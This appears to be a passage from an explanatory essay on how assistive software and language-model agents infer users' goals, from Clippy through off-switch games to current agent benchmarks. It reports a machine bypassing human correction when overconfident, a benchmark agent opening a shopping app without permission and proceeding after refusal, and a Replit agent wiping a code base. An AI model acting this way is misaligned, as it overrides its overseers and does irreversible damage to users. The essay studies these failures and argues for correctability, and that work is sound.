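The Excel prototype converted mouse and keyboard events into observations such as "menu surfing". A Bayesian network, a model of probabilistic links between causes and evidence, then estimated how likely the user was to have each of about 40 problems. Recent actions counted for more than old ones. The network also estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment, which most cockpit aids had not separated from the pilot's goal.

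The prototype offered help only when this second probability passed a threshold that users could change with a slider. The offer appeared in a small window that didn't interrupt typing. If the user ignored it, the window showed a brief apology and closed. Horvitz and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the prototype.

### What Microsoft kept and what it dropped

Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997. Its default character was an animated paperclip, soon known as Clippy. The released version differed a good deal from the prototype. Miller and Dorneich call it the largest and most fully deployed associate system up to 2006, though its developers had little contact with the people building associates for cockpits.

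| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | About 40 problems | Up to thousands in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time | A few recent, mostly single actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| User's skill | A lasting profile | Not considered |
| Unrequested help | When its probability passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |

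The Bayesian part of the Assistant ran only when the user asked for help. Horvitz writes that the Office team added the rules that made the character appear and offer tips, and that the researchers had worried the tips would distract people.

The best-known rule made the Assistant offer help with writing a letter when someone typed "Dear" and a name at the top of a new document. The inference that the user was writing a letter was nearly always right, but it was a mistake to assume that the user needed help. In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, calls this trigger "the mistake" and adds that accepting the offer opened a very complicated set of options. Nass, in *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, notes that the Assistant repeated the offer no matter how often the user had refused it.

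Stanford student Luke Swartz reached a similar conclusion after interviewing Word users and running an experiment for his thesis. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz considered the Assistant's main fault to be its unrequested offer to help write a letter, and found that such characters should follow ordinary manners and leave users feeling in control. Some users did find the Assistant helpful.

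Horvitz and Sinofsky disagree about whether the Office Assistant would have succeeded if it had used more of Lumière. Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate, because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. But the product never used Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt, so its failure is not evidence against that method, though there is also no evidence that the method would have worked for millions of people.

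Sinofsky also recalls that users in the team's extensive tests praised the Office Assistant more than most people would believe. But a test session is too short to show how someone will feel after the Assistant has offered to help with a letter fifty times.

Nass later tested a version of the Office Assistant that asked whether its help had been useful and, if the user said no, offered to send Microsoft an angry complaint. All 25 people who tried it liked it, although Nass had not improved its inferences. Users might have tired of the joke too, but the result suggests that people's opinion of an aid can change greatly while its accuracy stays the same.

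### When to act on an uncertain goal

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out a general rule for when a program should act without being told to. Let *p* be the probability that the user has a certain goal. Let *B* be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, if the user does have it, and *C* the loss from acting if the user doesn't. The program should act when

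*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

This has the same form as the earlier calculation for a pilot's time, but *B* and *C* can include annoyance and damage as well as time. If *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, the program should act only when *p* is above 80 per cent.

Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. Suppose a question lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, on the same scale, and the user always answers correctly. The program acts if the answer is yes, so the expected value of asking is *p* − 0.1.

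| Probability of the goal | Wait | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −3.75 | −0.05 | Wait |
| 50% | 0 | −1.50 | 0.40 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 99% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Act |

Asking is best between 10 and 97.5 per cent. If the penalty for asking is 0.5, because the user is busy, the range shrinks to between 50 and 87.5 per cent, and if it is 0.8 or more, asking is never best. This is one reason a question that suits an office worker may not suit a pilot under fire. The penalty for a mistake matters just as much. If the user can undo a wrong action with a penalty of only 0.1, a question with a penalty of 0.1 is never worthwhile.

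Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. The developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Users could set both thresholds. If LookOut couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week, which was less specific but more likely to be right.

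The rule works only if it uses the probability that the user wants help. The Office Assistant could have estimated a 98 per cent probability that someone was writing a letter when the chance that they wanted help was 5 per cent. If wanted help has a value of 1 and having to dismiss an unwanted offer has a value of −0.2, the program should offer help only when the chance that it is wanted is above 17 per cent. It should therefore not have offered help at 5 per cent, but would have done so if the rule had used the 98 per cent figure. *PRISM* (2026), a design for agents that offer help, estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether the user will accept it.

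### Why an uncertain machine should accept correction

Assistance games extend this reasoning to a machine that serves someone else's goals. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives their three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain about those preferences, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines a simple case in which a machine can take an action, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to stop it. Suppose again that *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, and that the machine is 90 per cent sure the human wants the action. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the machine defers to a human who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is wanted, so deferring is worth 0.9 on average. The machine does better by leaving the off switch working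 because it might be wrong about what the human wants. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by deferring.

The main objection to deferring is that people make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine has less reason to defer if it is very sure what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. If the person makes the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, deferring is worth 0.9 − 1.3*e*, which is better than acting unless *e* exceeds 31 per cent. But a machine that is 99 per cent sure does better to bypass anyone who errs more than about 4 per cent of the time. A very uncertain machine defers so often that it is of little use.

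This objection is serious for any aid that infers goals, because the aid may be overconfident. A program that assigns 99 per cent confidence to its inferences but is right only 80 per cent of the time would calculate that it should ignore corrections even when it is wrong. The Pilot's Associate avoided this problem with a fixed principle that the pilot was in charge, however confident the computer was.

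Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied assistance games to language models. At each turn their system, REVOIR, works roughly as follows:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The system simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action.
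3. If the user will be able to correct a wrong action, the system also estimates the value of acting and being corrected.
4. It asks a question only if that is worth more than acting, after subtracting the user's effort.

In simulated cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it could draw on examples of other users. A model from earlier research, trained to ask questions, satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a system that always asked.

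On a separate set of ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers. With a small model, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning models generally produced fewer clarifying questions when set to reason harder. The extra reasoning seems to have gone mostly into improving the answer rather than checking the interpretation of the question.

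These results support the theory, but they come from users simulated by language models, which don't get tired of questions as people do. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead.

### How well current assistants infer goals

In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of vague requests, models planned trips for simulated travellers who mentioned their preferences gradually and indirectly. A traveller who wanted direct flights might say only that their schedule was always tight. On average, the models' answers matched everything the traveller wanted only 20 per cent of the time. In the main version of the test, Claude 4 Sonnet, the model that asked questions most effectively, uncovered 26 per cent of the preferences that way. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

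When Qian and colleagues let models suggest several options and scored only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although it had uncovered only 13 per cent of the preferences by asking. OFMspert's broad linking rule had raised its share of explained actions in much the same way. A long list of flights may well include the right one, but an agent that buys the ticket has to pick a single flight.

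Newer models still differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with information missing, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, they were on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through their actions, respectively. By then an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

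*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested more recent agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent.

Many of the questions were poor. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out, 53 per cent concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the user's requirements. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task with and without a question, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five. The worse results were partly due to the simulated users, whose answers contradicted the task 9 per cent of the time.

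Models can do better than this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. It asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague requests, and it correctly decided whether to ask 84 per cent of the time across vague and complete requests. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that three models asked more often as their estimates became less certain, as Horvitz's rule requires. But GPT-5 asked far more often than the others, and GPT-4.1 almost always acted without asking.

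Offering help without a request is harder, because the agent has to infer both the user's goal and whether the user wants help. *HALO* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Lu and colleagues, whose trained agents scored 66 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed opportunities to help and unwanted offers. If the agents made both mistakes equally often, about a third of their offers were unwanted.

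More reasoning can make a model more likely to offer unwanted help. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a user has several browser tabs open, one of them about Google Gemini. When the model answers directly, it correctly predicts that the user doesn't need help. When it reasons step by step, it infers that the user may be doing research, that the research may be difficult, and that the user may therefore want help. Each step sounds reasonable, but nothing the user did supports the conclusion.

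### Agents that can spend money

These mistakes matter more when an agent can use its user's accounts. "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (Fortune, December 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. Suppose such an agent reads an email exchange and wrongly infers that its user wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday. Searching for flights would waste only a little time, but if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket or tells a client that the user is coming, the user may be unable to undo the damage.

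Agents have made this kind of mistake in tests. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on phones, one agent wrongly inferred that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and started browsing without permission. The benchmark also has a category for agents that go ahead after the user has refused.

Documented cases outside tests are harder to find. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues illustrate the danger of misinterpretation with a 2025 Business Insider report that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a company's code base. But the agent may have understood its user's goal and still used a destructive method or ignored an instruction. Investigators would need a record of the goal the agent had inferred to tell which of these happened.

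### Four cockpit lessons

The first lesson, suggested by the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, is to show the user the inferred goal. A language model can do this in one sentence, such as "I'm assuming you want the cheapest refundable ticket." *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, found that some already noted an ambiguity and continued under a stated assumption. Stating an assumption takes less of the user's effort than asking a question, because the user has to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

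None of these studies compared agents that show their inferred goal with identical agents that hide it, so there is still little direct evidence that showing the goal helps, as was true in the cockpit. Showing it may also lead the user to adopt a plausible but wrong goal, since the Lumière volunteers followed suggestions that had nothing to do with their task. For an agent buying a ticket, "Which matters more, price or flexibility?" is a safer question than "You want the cheapest ticket, right?"

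There is better evidence for making correction easy. REVOIR needed less clarification when users could correct it, and the threshold rule explains why. Corrections also have to last. Users could dismiss the Office Assistant's offer in a moment, but it came back with the next letter. Some actions can't be corrected once taken, so an agent can make mistakes easier to fix by delaying those actions. For example, a user can easily fix an email if the agent holds it as a draft for approval instead of sending it.

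The third lesson is to match the agent's initiative to the harm a mistake would do. If finding the right flight gains the user 1 point and clearing away a wrong list of flights loses 0.1, the agent should search whenever the goal is more than 9 per cent likely. If buying the wrong ticket loses 20 points, it should buy without asking only when the goal is more than 95 per cent likely. If it can ask first and the question loses 0.1 points, that threshold rises to 99.5 per cent.

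Current agents follow this lesson only in part. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked questions in 78 per cent of action tasks where the user wanted to review the work first, but in 16 per cent of those where the user had told them to act. They were sensibly following the user's stated preference, but that is different from weighing the possible damage. The gap between 52 per cent and none on the same kind of office task suggests that asking also depends heavily on the model.

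The last lesson, not to read silence as consent, has the least direct evidence. It comes from the Pilot's Associate, where a pilot who ignored a proposal could look the same as one who had rejected it. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure that its user wants a ticket, and says it will buy one in ten minutes unless the user objects. Users who want the ticket stay silent 90 per cent of the time, and those who don't want it stay silent 60 per cent of the time, mostly because they haven't seen the message. Silence raises the probability that the user wants the ticket only from 60 to 69 per cent, which is too low to justify buying it if a mistaken purchase does at least four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

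LookOut took the safer approach of withdrawing its offer when the user didn't respond. The same default suits an agent that works while its user is asleep or in a meeting, at least for actions the user can't reverse. It would be needlessly strict for tidying a folder.

### Where the comparison with cockpits breaks down

Language models don't need the hand-written plans that OPAL relied on, and they can propose a goal that no engineer listed. Developers can also train them on large collections of recorded behaviour. *Act2Intention* (2026), for example, contains 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions from 52 phone apps, though some of this data was generated automatically. This removes much of the labour that held back the plan-goal graph. However, while OPAL could fail to explain a sensible action, a language model can generate a plan to explain nearly any action, so it may infer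 a purpose where there was none, as with the browser tabs.

Users of current agents can also say what they want. When a pilot turned, the turn was usually the only evidence of intent the computer had, whereas someone who types "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" has already stated most of what OPAL would have had to infer. The agent mainly has to infer what the user leaves out, such as how much they will pay and whether they mind changing planes. Cockpit aids were designed to recognise goals, so they offer little guidance on how to infer such preferences, though Schneider's work on drone operators addressed a similar problem.

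The third difference makes the agent's job harder. GT-CATS could rely on pilots' shared training, but nobody teaches the public a standard way to plan a holiday or answer email. An unusual action is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake, and an inference that is right for most people may be wrong for a particular user. The helicopter pilots also had two weeks to learn what their associate would do before giving their opinion of it. People who connect a personal agent to their email may get no training at all, and are likely to learn how it behaves from what it does on their behalf.
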